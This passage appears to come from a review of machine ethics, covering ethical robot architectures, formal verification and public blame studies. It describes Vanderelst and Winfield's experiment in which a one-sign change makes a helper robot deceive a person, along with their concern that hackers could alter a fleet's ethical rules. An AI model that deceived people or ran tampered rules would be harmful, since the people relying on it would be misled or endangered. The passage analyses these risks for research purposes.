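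A also relied on an external camera system to track the robots, on the programmers to supply the hole's location, and on a laptop to run the engine. Its predictions were based on H continuing in a straight line, which a real person might not do. The experiment shows that a robot can act on predicted harm in real time when it has accurate information about its surroundings.

### Making an ethical robot aggressive

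An engine that can predict which actions will help a person can also predict which will harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, imagine a person who plays a shell game against a swindler and has a robot assistant that can see which cup hides the ball. They staged a version with two 60 cm tall humanoid robots. One stood in for the person and walked towards one of two positions on the floor, only one of which was correct.

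The assistant had information about which position was correct. About once a second, it evaluated five options: doing nothing, walking to the left or right position, or pointing to the left or right position. For each option, it predicted where both robots would end up and scored each robot higher the further it would be from the wrong position.

One line of code combined these two scores into a final score, q. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in a preprint of the same study, give three versions of it, where q(person) is the stand-in's score and q(robot) is the assistant's own:

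- **Ethical, q = q(person).** The assistant pointed to the correct position if the stand-in was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise did nothing.
- **Competitive, q = q(robot).** The assistant walked to the correct position itself, and got in the stand-in's way if it was going there too.
- **Aggressive, q = −q(person).** The assistant pointed to the wrong position if the stand-in was heading for the correct one, and otherwise did nothing.

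The third version differs from the first by a minus sign, and it deceives the stand-in without benefiting itself. The deception worked partly because the programmers had made the stand-in follow the assistant's pointing. A person might stop trusting the assistant after losing once or twice.

In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield still advocated ethical robots, but thought engineers couldn't prevent the robots' misuse without regulation and legislation. By 2018 they had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots at all, including driverless cars. A dishonest manufacturer could tamper with the ethical rules, or a user could choose bad settings. They worried most about a hacker changing the rules for a whole fleet of cars. Encryption would help, as would a secure server that checks the rules and disables them if the check fails, but neither would stop a hacker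 prepared to steal the keys.

They argue that ethical robots are uniquely vulnerable because a few rules control what they do, and that a hacker would find it harder to turn an ordinary car into a weapon. This is plausible for their assistant, but the aggressive version also relied on predicting what the stand-in would do. Any robot that works closely with people needs some ability to predict their actions. A delivery robot that predicts pedestrians' movements to avoid them could probably become dangerous after a similar change, even if nobody had called its software ethical. The experiment is therefore a good reason to protect the code that scores outcomes in any such robot, but a weaker reason to leave out ethical rules.

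### The Andersons' medication robot

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted a robot to learn its ethical principle from cases on which ethicists agree. They started from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of prima facie duties, which we should follow unless a more important duty overrides them. Ross gave no general procedure for deciding which duty takes priority, so the Andersons used machine learning to find one.

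*Robot Be Good*, in Scientific American, describes a Nao robot that could walk to a patient, bring the medicine, talk to the patient and email an overseer, usually a doctor. It had three duties: to prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. Reminding a competent adult too often, or reporting a refusal too soon, would violate the last duty.

The overseer first tells the robot when the medicine is due, how much harm missing it could do and how long that harm would take to develop. The overseer also enters how much good the medicine could do and how soon that benefit would be lost. The robot uses this information to calculate how far each possible action satisfies or violates each duty, and it updates these scores as time passes.

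The learned principle is that the robot should challenge the patient's decision if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The table applies this principle to a patient who is late taking her medicine. Each group of three scores rates preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, in that order, from −2 to +2. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a critique of the Andersons' approach, gives the scores in the first row and the score for reminding in the last row, and the other scores are invented.

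| Situation | Remind | Don't remind | Adding up the scores | The principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An hour late, no risk yet | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, +2 | Don't remind (2 beats −1) | Don't remind |
| Some harm likely soon | +1, 0, −1 | −1, 0, +2 | Don't remind (1 beats 0) | Remind |
| Serious harm likely soon | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Remind (3 beats −2) | Remind |

The critique adds up the scores to reach a decision, but the Andersons' robot doesn't. In the second row, the patient's autonomy outweighs the harm if the robot adds up the scores, but under the Andersons' principle, it reminds her because staying quiet would fail to prevent harm. Counting harm double would fix this example, but Anderson and Anderson (2014) say in *GenEth* that they had already proved that fixed weights can't capture all the relationships between the duties.

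If the patient keeps refusing, the robot tells the overseer only when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) imagine a more capable version in a care home. A resident who is busy talking asks to take his medicine later, and the robot agrees. When he ignores a second reminder, the robot tells a nurse because he will soon be in a lot of pain.

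This behaviour is sensible, but the robot makes only some of the moral decisions. A doctor's entry that considerable harm will follow in four hours, for example, largely determines when the robot will speak up. The robot also relies on the overseer to deal with a refusal, so it couldn't resolve Scheutz's case, where the supervisor is unreachable and the patient is begging for a drug.

### How the Andersons' program learns

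GenEth is a general version of the Andersons' learning program. An ethicist gives it cases with two possible actions each, says which action is better and scores how far each one satisfies the relevant duties. The program starts with a rule so loose that it ranks every action above every other, then tightens the rule until its rankings match the ethicist's in every case. If a single condition can't cover all the cases, the program adds an alternative, joined by "or".

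Anderson and Anderson demonstrate this with software that can take control of a car from its driver. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the ethicist would leave the driver in control. Taking control and leaving the driver in control differ only in respect for the driver's autonomy, so the program learns to prefer an action unless it is at least two points worse than the other on autonomy.

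In the second case, the driver is weaving in and out of the lane for no apparent reason. Taking control is two points better for staying in the lane and two points worse for autonomy, and the ethicist prefers it. The first rule would get this wrong. The program now prefers an action if either of these is true:

- It is at least one point better for staying in the lane.
- It is no more than one point worse for staying in the lane, and no more than one point worse for autonomy.

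After six cases, the rule has five alternatives. Under one, an action is preferable if it is at least a point better for staying in the lane, and under another, if it is at least a point better for preventing imminent harm.

The duties to stay in the lane and to prevent harm can conflict. If a driver leaves the lane to avoid a child, taking control would mean steering back towards her. Taking control is better for staying in the lane, and leaving the driver alone is better for preventing harm, so the rule ranks each action above the other. None of the six cases involves a conflict between these duties, so they gave the program no basis for ranking them. Anderson and Anderson accept that the rule doesn't cover everything and expect more cases to improve it. But someone has to notice which cases are missing, and an exhaustive check of the rule for contradictions would help.

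They also tested GenEth's principles by asking five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because about 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist, the rate of agreement is 95 out of 112, or 85%. The ethicists disagreed with the program most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who refuses treatment, which is close to the question the medication robot faces.

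### Spreading risk on the road

A medication robot can wait before it acts, but a car often has less than a second. In 2023 Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published a trajectory planner, which is software that chooses a car's path over the next few seconds. It considers how each possible path would distribute risk among the people on the road. For each person, it calculates:

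risk = probability of a collision × estimated harm

The harm estimate depends on factors such as the speed of the collision and whether the person is inside a vehicle. The planner then combines five principles:

- Minimise the total risk to everyone.
- Give priority to whoever would be worst off.
- Treat people equally, by avoiding large differences in risk.
- Take account of who is responsible for creating the danger.
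- Keep each person's risk below a maximum acceptable level.

Suppose the car is about to overtake a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the other lane. The numbers here are invented. Passing close to the cyclist has a 2% chance of hitting her, with a harm of 0.5, so her risk is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010. The car's passenger has almost no risk. Moving further out halves the cyclist's risk to 0.005 but creates a 2% chance of a collision with the lorry, with a harm to the passenger of 0.3, so his risk is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006.

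Passing close has the lower total risk (0.010 against 0.011), but moving out shares the risk more equally, so the planner's choice depends on how much weight its designers give to each principle. Staying behind the cyclist would probably be safer than either, but minimizing risk alone would mean never driving at all, so the designers also have to decide how much extra risk to accept for a faster journey.

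This approach is useful because it addresses decisions that drivers make every day, such as how much room to give a cyclist. The Moral Machine survey asked about a rare problem, whom a car should kill in an unavoidable crash.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Compared with a version that counted only the risk to the car's own occupants, it reduced the risk to other road users but somewhat increased the risk to the occupants. This is roughly what one would expect, given the scores the two versions minimise. The simulations therefore support the claim that the software carries out its principles, but how well it would protect people on a real street depends on how accurately it estimates probabilities and harms.

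### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles per hour. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month.

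In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars. It said in its recall notice to the federal road safety regulator that the collision detection software could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed where it was. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact and failed to keep track of the woman's position.

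According to these findings, the car misperceived what had happened and then followed its fixed rule for that kind of crash, which was to get out of the way of traffic. There is no sign that it weighed the woman's safety against anything else.

More moral reasoning would probably not have helped. A planner like Geisslinger's can only count the risk to people the software is tracking. If the software has lost track of the woman, the planner assigns her no risk and rates pulling over as safe. Sharkey made much the same criticism of Arkin's governor, which depended on other systems for its facts.

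A better fixed rule might have helped, such as requiring the car to stay still after any collision until a person has checked that nobody is trapped. But a stationary car can block an ambulance or cause another crash, so someone has to decide how sure a car must be that nobody is underneath before it moves. That is a moral judgement, but Cruise's engineers could have made it long before the crash.

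### Reinforcement learning with moral reasons

Later designs use more machine learning or try to take account of individual users' values. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, starts with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Designers usually try to make such software ethical by adding moral rewards and penalties, but Dargasz thinks this tends to commit them to judging actions only by their consequences.

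In the thesis, the software instead learns reasons. In its test world, an agent has to deliver a parcel across a narrow bridge. If the agent collides with people, they may fall into the water, and anyone who has fallen in will drown unless the agent rescues them.

At first the agent may ignore someone who is drowning. A "moral judge" then tells the agent it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds a rule: if someone is in the water, rescue them. It can learn not to push people off the bridge in the same way, and can also learn which rule has priority when it can't obey both. One part of the software blocks forbidden moves, and another learns how to carry out rescues.

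Dargasz tested a prototype in simulated bridge worlds. The prototype learned its duties from a judge's feedback and acted on them. Dargasz also compared it with software that learns from separate moral and practical rewards. The judge was a program with fixed rules, so the tests didn't examine how the prototype would cope with people who contradict each other or change their minds.

The agent's reasons are also only as good as the judge's. Dargasz suggests that an agent is arguably reasoning soundly if it has learned to put rescue first and so pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. Many people would disagree, especially as the person it pushes may drown too. Designers can easily find the mistake in a readable list of reasons. If the agent had learned only from rewards, they might have to work out from its behaviour why it pushed someone.

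### A language model as governor

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, propose a governor for robot arms. "Neuro-symbolic" means that it combines a neural network with explicit rules. The network is DistilBERT, a small language model, which they trained on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. It reads a description of the robot's task and estimates the probability that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates:

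risk = 0.6 × probability of being unsafe + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance

Uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of the model's preferred answer, and variance measures how far apart the probabilities of the two answers are. If the risk reaches a set threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task.

As one of the last two terms rises, the other falls. Uncertainty is highest when the model assigns equal probability to "safe" and "unsafe", which is when the variance is zero. The variance is highest when the model assigns all the probability to one label, even if that label is "safe". It isn't clear why higher variance should make a task riskier.

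The model classified about 73% of the descriptions correctly. It missed 419 of the 1,285 unsafe descriptions, about a third, and wrongly flagged 324 safe ones. During training, its error rose on new examples while it fell on the training examples, a sign that the model was memorising them. A conservative safety filter, which is how the paper presents the governor, should miss fewer dangers and raise more false alarms. A lower threshold might achieve this, though it would also stop more harmless tasks.

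The robot-arm tests used simulated tasks that the governor read as text. It had no camera, so it couldn't detect a person's hand under the arm. A stronger language model would probably classify the descriptions better, but "put the box on the table" sounds safe even when there is a hand on the table. The paper leaves such dangers to ordinary safety sensors, and its planned work includes adding vision and sensing how close people are.

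### A robot that negotiates with itself

Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, consider a robot that is helping one person when another asks for help. In their example, the robot is urgently taking Alice, who has a small child, to a bathroom when Bob, who is elderly, interrupts and asks it to take him to a pharmacy.

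Each user has told the robot, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much priority different groups should get. These are the rankings that matter here:

| Who should get priority | Alice's ranking | Bob's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| People in a hurry | 3 | 3 |

The robot then negotiates on behalf of both of them, and reveals one fact about a user at a time.

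1. It makes Bob's offer first: he is elderly. By Alice's rankings, this is worth 2, but her own claim is worth 4 + 3 = 7, because she has a child and is in a hurry. The robot rejects the offer on her behalf.
2. It makes Alice's first offer: she has a small child. By Bob's own rankings, this is worth 5, and his claim is worth only 4. The robot accepts on his behalf and continues to the bathroom.

If neither side accepts, the robot uses a default rule such as first come, first served. Legal requirements and emergencies override the whole procedure.

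Bob loses by his own standards, which is a nice feature. But the robot adds up the rankings for everything that applies to a user, so someone with several minor claims can beat someone with one serious claim. Users also have a reason to exaggerate. Reichert and colleagues would check some emergencies, for instance by scanning a boarding pass, but leave a full treatment of dishonest users to future work. Revealing one fact at a time protects privacy less than it would between two robots, since this robot already holds both users' information. It has to avoid disclosing either user's information to the other and delete it afterwards.

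They tested the system with ten fictional users in a simulation of TIAGo, a wheeled service robot. Either user in each of the 45 possible pairs could interrupt the other, which made 90 cases. In all 90 cases, the robot's decision matched the answer the researchers had worked out by hand. In separate tests with up to 100 rankings per user, decisions usually took between 1 and 1.6 seconds, including about a second of start-up time.

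The perfect score means the software follows the procedure correctly. It is little evidence that Bob would accept the result while he waits for his medicine, so the researchers suggest studies with real users. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for this kind of negotiation in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*. They argue that people's ethical preferences differ and change, so designers can't settle them all in advance, and machines should negotiate between them within legal limits. Their example is a drone that monitors the environment and has to balance accurate data against battery use, disturbance to wildlife and the privacy of people who live nearby. The drone would have to find out what those people want, even though they never chose to use it.

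## What can be proved about a machine's ethical behaviour

Reichert and colleagues tested their negotiating robot on 90 cases, but a robot in use will meet cases that nobody has tried. A formal proof can show that a program always acts as its rules require, given the facts it has stored as beliefs. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) prefer proof to testing because a robot that has passed every test can still fail later.

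The main technique is model checking, in which software searches all the states a program can reach for one that breaks a stated property. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield explain in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) that a checker can examine either a simplified model of the program or the program itself. Checking the program avoids the risk that the model and the code differ, but the checker has to be able to find every possible run of the code. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), the checking doesn't slow the robot down, because engineers do it before the robot starts work.

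### An aircraft with no good options

In 2016, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster published the best-known use of model checking on ethical choices. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues had tried an early version on a simulated unmanned civilian aircraft.

The aircraft normally follows plans that comply with aviation rules. If no plan applies, or the plans have failed, it requests new ones from a route planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns that the plan might violate, and ranks each concern with a number that is higher for worse violations. The aircraft's decision-making program compares plans by the most serious concern each one violates. If two plans tie, it compares the less serious concerns.

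In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe landing site:

| Landing site | Concerns the plan might violate, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The field with people is the worst option because it has the only concern of rank 5. The other two tie at rank 4, and the program chooses the road because the power-line field also has a concern of rank 3.

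This method is easy to check, but it ignores how likely or serious a particular violation is. The aircraft would cause a guaranteed blackout across a town to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of injuring somebody.

### What the checker proved

The 2013 team ran the model checker on a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The unmanned aircraft has turned right, as the rules require, but the other aircraft is still coming towards it. It has three plans left:

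- Turn left, which breaks the turn-right rule.
- Return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft.
- Make an emergency landing, which breaks the low-flying rule and risks hitting both an aircraft and objects on the ground.

The checker allowed the other aircraft to appear or disappear at any moment, so it covered every order in which the plans might succeed or fail. It proved one property for each of the four concerns, which in words is roughly:

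*Always, if the program believes its chosen plan violates a concern, it believes that every untried plan violates a concern at least as serious.*

Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

These four properties don't guarantee that the aircraft picks the best plan. Suppose turning left fails, and it has to choose between returning to base and an emergency landing. Because both risk hitting an aircraft, which is the most serious concern, all four properties would hold even if the program chose the emergency landing, which has two further drawbacks. Dennis and colleagues say that engineers can prove further properties to show that the program always chooses the most ethical plan.

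Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, state the 2016 result in a stronger form: if the program selected a plan that violated a principle, all the other available plans were worse. They added a fourth possible site to the emergency landing example, an empty field where landing violated no principle. Each site could be available or not, which gives 16 combinations. The checker confirmed that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available.

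### Obeying the wrong rules

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, distinguish proving that a program implements its rules correctly from showing that the rules are the right ones.

In an example from the 2013 paper, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail on a runway, and it can turn left into some lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards a manned aircraft. The text ranks hitting the manned aircraft as the worst outcome, and the program turns left. But the printed code, presumably because of a misprint, reverses the ranks, making damage to the unmanned aircraft the worst outcome. A program with those ranks would head for the manned aircraft, and a checker could still prove that it obeyed its ranking. To catch the mistake, someone would have to specify separately what the aircraft should do on that runway.

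Dennis and Fisher had a similar problem with a smart home that was supposed to evacuate people in a fire. They programmed it with the principle of double effect, which can permit an action with a bad side effect but forbids using something bad as the means to something good. Turning the lights on had a value of −1 because it used electricity, and getting people to safety had a value of +10. At night, people needed the lights to see their way out. Turning them on therefore counted as a bad means to a good end, so the house left them off and the evacuation failed.

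The system's developers could not agree on how to fix this. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity use as a separate consequence of having the lights on, so that it is no longer part of the means of escape. The example strongly supports checking specific scenarios, even when everyone has read and approved the rules.

### Two soldiers and one health pack

Bringsjord and colleagues, at Rensselaer, want a robot to act only if it can prove that the action is permissible under an ethical code that people have chosen and written in deontic logic. If the robot can't determine whether the action is permissible, it should stop and consult those people.

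A 2006 study described two hospital robots. One could switch off a patient's life support to provide organs for five other people, and the other could delay another patient's expensive pain relief to save money. The researchers wrote four ethical codes and tested which of them guaranteed that neither robot would take these actions. Only the code that required both robots to refrain gave that guarantee. The proof is useful for checking a code before a hospital adopts it, but people still had to write the code and decide which outcome was best.

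The group's RAIR Lab later built a simulated robot that has to give health packs to injured soldiers. It finds two soldiers but has only one pack:

1. It is obliged to help soldier A.
2. It is obliged to help soldier B.
3. It can't give the whole pack to both.

Winfield's rescue robot often dithered in a similar situation and saved nobody. The Rensselaer robot recognises the conflict and looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack in half, that satisfies its obligations well enough. Otherwise, it forces itself to choose one soldier. This prevents the robot from freezing, but someone still has to decide whether half a pack is enough and, if it isn't, who should get the whole one.

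The robot reasons in a logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus. Each obligation in it applies to a particular agent, time and situation, and the logic can also express what the agent knows, believes and intends. This makes it better than standard deontic logic at handling duties that somebody has already broken. Bringsjord and colleagues give an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm:

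- Jones ought to perform life-saving surgery.
- It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient he is going to.
- If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
- He doesn't perform it.

In standard deontic logic, the first two statements imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, and the last two imply that he ought not to. These conclusions contradict each other, as with the robot medic's two duties, although a hospital could easily face such a situation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) say in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* that their version of obligation blocks the standard contradictions of this kind.

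They also used the calculus to automate the doctrine of double effect. Their software permitted switching a runaway trolley away from two people and onto a track where it would kill one. It rejected pushing someone in front of the trolley, because that person's death would be the means of saving the two. Each run took 0.6 to 1.1 seconds to simulate the events, plus extra time to check the ethical conditions. That would be too slow for a car about to crash, even though each scenario involved fewer than 40 formulas. In 2019, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler were still looking for new ways to automate such proofs (*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*).

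### Finding a conflict between SLEEC rules

SLEEC rules are easier for people outside logic to read. They express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements in the form "when this happens, then do that, unless something else is true, in which case do another thing". Here are two invented rules for a care robot:

- **Privacy:** When the patient asks for privacy, then close the door.
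- **Heat:** When the room reaches 26°C, then open the door.

Each rule is sensible on its own. To find the conflict, a designer first has to tell the checker that the robot must never have to open and close the door at the same time. The checker then tries each combination of conditions:

| Patient wants privacy | Room is 26°C or hotter | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing |
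| Yes | No | Close the door |
| No | Yes | Open the door |
| Yes | Yes | Close and open the door: conflict |

The designers could add "unless the room is 26°C or hotter, in which case ask to keep the door open" to the privacy rule and "unless the patient wants privacy, in which case do nothing" to the heat rule. When the checker runs again, the last row requires only a question. The checker found the conflict, but the designers have to decide how to balance privacy against heat.

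### Enforcing the rules while a robot runs

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents software that applies SLEEC rules while a robot works. The software monitors the situation, works out which rules apply and sends the required actions to the robot, which overrides its earlier plans.

A set of nine rules governs a humanoid that helps patients with diabetes during rehabilitation. One rule covers a patient who isn't exercising. The robot shows the next exercise after a minute, but if the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they want to do. If they also have a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

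The order of the exceptions matters because each one applies only if all the earlier ones do. So if a patient completed every repetition and then felt faint, the robot would show the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid interrupting sessions unnecessarily, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's other software. A hospital would need to check that this software handles them.

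In 750 randomly generated test cases, the system always selected the actions the rules required. It added 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. These timings come from a small wheeled robot with simulated sensor readings, connected to a separate computer that ran the enforcement software. The team also demonstrated the exercise rule on ARI, a real humanoid, but that prototype didn't yet implement time limits such as the one-minute wait.

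The 76-millisecond delay is probably acceptable for a care robot, since a person walking at normal speed covers about 11 centimetres in that time. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of the delay. With much larger sets of rules, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses roughly quadrupled it.

### Brundage's critique

In *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014), Miles Brundage argued that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more likely but can't guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of machines and the complexity of the world. He added that even a complete technical solution wouldn't be enough to ensure that intelligent machines were good for society. Later work on verification mostly supports his claim about guarantees, but also offers some ways to reduce the problems.

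The complexity of the world affects both the facts a robot relies on and the rules it follows. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* points out that mistakes in perception can undermine even a perfect ethical reasoner. In the 2013 aircraft scenarios, programmers supplied the plans and their ethical labels by hand. If a real planner labelled a road as empty when a cyclist was on it, the aircraft might land on the cyclist without violating any property the checker had proved. Dennis and Fisher's 2018 paper proposes separating the software that gathers evidence from the software that makes the ethical decision. Engineers could then prove properties of the decision software and assess the accuracy of the evidence separately.

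A proof also can't show that designers have thought of every rule they need. De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academic experts about their rules, and one suggested adding a rule for patients who complain of tiredness. Interviews like these are slow, and their results depend on whom the researchers ask, but a conflict checker would not have found the missing rule.

People also disagree about values. Dennis and Fisher (2018) accept that without an agreed moral framework, this kind of reasoning can probably at best choose correctly most of the time. Autili and colleagues add that even an explicit requirement may have no single correct interpretation. For example, how much their monitoring drone may disturb wildlife could depend on the season. They want designers to specify how the machine learns and updates people's preferences. Engineers might then be able to prove that no update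 removes a legal limit, a more realistic aim than proving that every choice is right.

Computing power limits how much a checker can cover. Twenty yes-or-no conditions produce over a million combinations, and each further condition doubles the number. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reported that model checkers couldn't yet handle changing circumstances in real time. Enforcement software like that of De Sanctis and colleagues avoids much of this work by evaluating only the current situation, but a conflict the designers missed may then first come up while the robot is with a patient.

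Learned components are even harder to verify. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs and intended to kill it. The doctrine of double effect permits only the other car's action, so a checker would need to know what each car intended. They say a checker can't determine this if the car is a complete black box, and that asking the car would mean relying on its honesty.

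In a 2024 paper, Dennis and Fisher suggested that a machine could learn its users' values but store them as readable rules. It could then check new rules against standard scenarios and alert people if they conflicted with ordinary ethics. For systems that store no such rules, Dennis and Fisher thought formal verification might not yet be possible, which leaves testing. Engineers can constrain a learned system with a verified set of rules, but if that system also supplies the facts, the rules have the same weakness as Arkin's governor.

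## What people expect of machines that make moral choices

Formal checking can make sure a robot follows its rules, but people still have to choose them. In Malle and Scheutz's theory of moral competence, many of these rules come from the community where the robot works. Designers then need to know what that community expects, and whether it expects the same of a machine as of a person. Psychologists have mostly studied this by giving people short written stories about humans and robots. Pollsters have asked more directly about real technologies, especially weapons.

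### Four miners or one

Malle, Scheutz and three colleagues published the first such comparison in 2015. In two online experiments, a total of 316 participants read about a runaway train that was about to kill four miners. A repairman, who was human in some versions and a robot in others, could switch the train to a side track, where it would kill one miner instead.

People more strongly expected the robot to switch the train than they expected the human to. They generally thought the human was allowed to switch it, but still blamed him more for doing so than for doing nothing. They blamed the robot about equally either way, and if it did nothing, they blamed it more than a human who did nothing.

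Whether people want a machine to sacrifice one person to save more depends on how that person dies. Scheutz and Malle tried a version in which the repairman uses one person as a means of saving the other four. People then thought the sacrifice was worse than doing nothing, whether a human or a robot made it. According to PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, Yuyan Zhang and colleagues also found little or no difference in how people judged humans and AI in footbridge cases, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone in front of it. So people seem to hold robots to something like the doctrine of double effect, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord automated.

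The original result also appeared in Japan. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz's *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* compared participants in the United States and Japan and found similar patterns of blame for robots that fail to intervene.

### A pilot, a drone and an AI

The same researchers got a rather different result when they moved the dilemma to a war. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz), which also appeared as a book chapter in 2019, borrows the plot of the film *Eye in the Sky*. Commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but the blast would endanger a child. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI decides either to launch the strike or to cancel it.

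In the first of three studies, 720 people each read one version. They said whether the decision was morally wrong and rated the blame it deserved from 0 to 100. These are the shares who called it wrong:

| Decision | Human pilot | Drone or AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the strike | 26% | 20% |
| Launch the strike | 15% | 28% |

Blame followed the same pattern. People blamed the pilot more than the machines for cancelling and less for launching. These differences were small. For cancelling, the gap was 0.28 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person who judged the pilot would give more blame than a randomly chosen person who judged a machine about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

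Malle and colleagues considered two explanations. People might think a pilot has a stronger duty to launch, or they might accept different excuses from pilots and machines. To tell these apart, they asked participants in two further studies what the pilot or machine *should* do. About 83% said the pilot should launch, 83% said the AI should, and 80% said the drone should, so duty doesn't explain the difference in blame. The second study, with 549 people, also found the same pattern of blame for a pilot and an AI.

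They therefore prefer the second explanation, that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command. People then excuse him for launching an approved strike and resent it when he cancels one, but they don't see the machine as a subordinate in the same way. In the third study, with 556 people, the commanders gave the pilot full authority to decide. The gap between the blame for cancelling and for launching narrowed from over 20 points to 8.5, as this explanation predicts, but the change fell just short of statistical significance.

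In one respect, this is the opposite of the mine result, where people blamed the *robot* more for failing to act. A designer who had read only the mine study would have drawn the wrong conclusion about drones.

Malle and colleagues also excluded everyone whose comments showed that they didn't accept a machine as a moral decision-maker, which was 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone. This makes sense if the aim is to compare blame among people who accept the premise, but it makes the groups harder to compare, because there was no matching reason to exclude anyone who read about the pilot. The exclusions are also a finding, because they show how many people rejected the idea of a machine making moral decisions. Most of those excluded gave the machine little or no blame.

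Malle and colleagues suggest that if designers want people to treat a robot like a human moral agent, they must place it explicitly within a structure of social relations and norms. This could backfire with a weapon. If people excuse a drone because it obeyed its commanders, they may excuse an obvious war crime, for which the law doesn't accept orders as a defence. They might also blame a robot more for refusing an order, which Arkin wanted his governor to be able to do.

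### Newer experiments on blame

*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes over 80 randomised experiments, from which researchers concluded that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions. On this view, a care robot that accidentally gave the wrong dose would get less credit for good intentions than a nurse who made the same mistake.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that people blamed whoever broke a norm, and that it made no difference whether this was a human or a machine. In their third study, more blame for one party meant less for the other, so blaming a machine could reduce the blame on its operator.

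*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 people. Participants approved less of an AI doctor's decision to withdraw life support than of the same decision by a human doctor, even when the AI only recommended it. Approval did not differ when the doctor kept life support on, or when the doctor actively ended the life of a patient who had asked to die. Participants' doubts about the AI's competence and its ability to explain itself accounted for part of the lower approval of AI decisions to withdraw life support.

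If so, the problem may shrink as medical AI improves and people notice the improvement. The exception for patients who ask to die also suggests that people mind a machine's decision less when the patient has made the important choice.

Small changes in wording can affect how people assign moral responsibility to robots. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments on good and bad side effects. Participants' judgments reversed when the researchers removed phrases describing the agent's state of mind and clarified the question about responsibility. Participants then gave both humans and robots more praise, and credited them with more intention, when the result was good. Saying that a robot "doesn't care" about a harm implies that it has something like a mind.

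*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, which covers the United States, Japan and Germany, calls the evidence mixed and strongly dependent on context. That seems right. The experiments are good evidence that people are willing to blame machines in a story, but not that they follow any one rule when they do.

### Robots that protest

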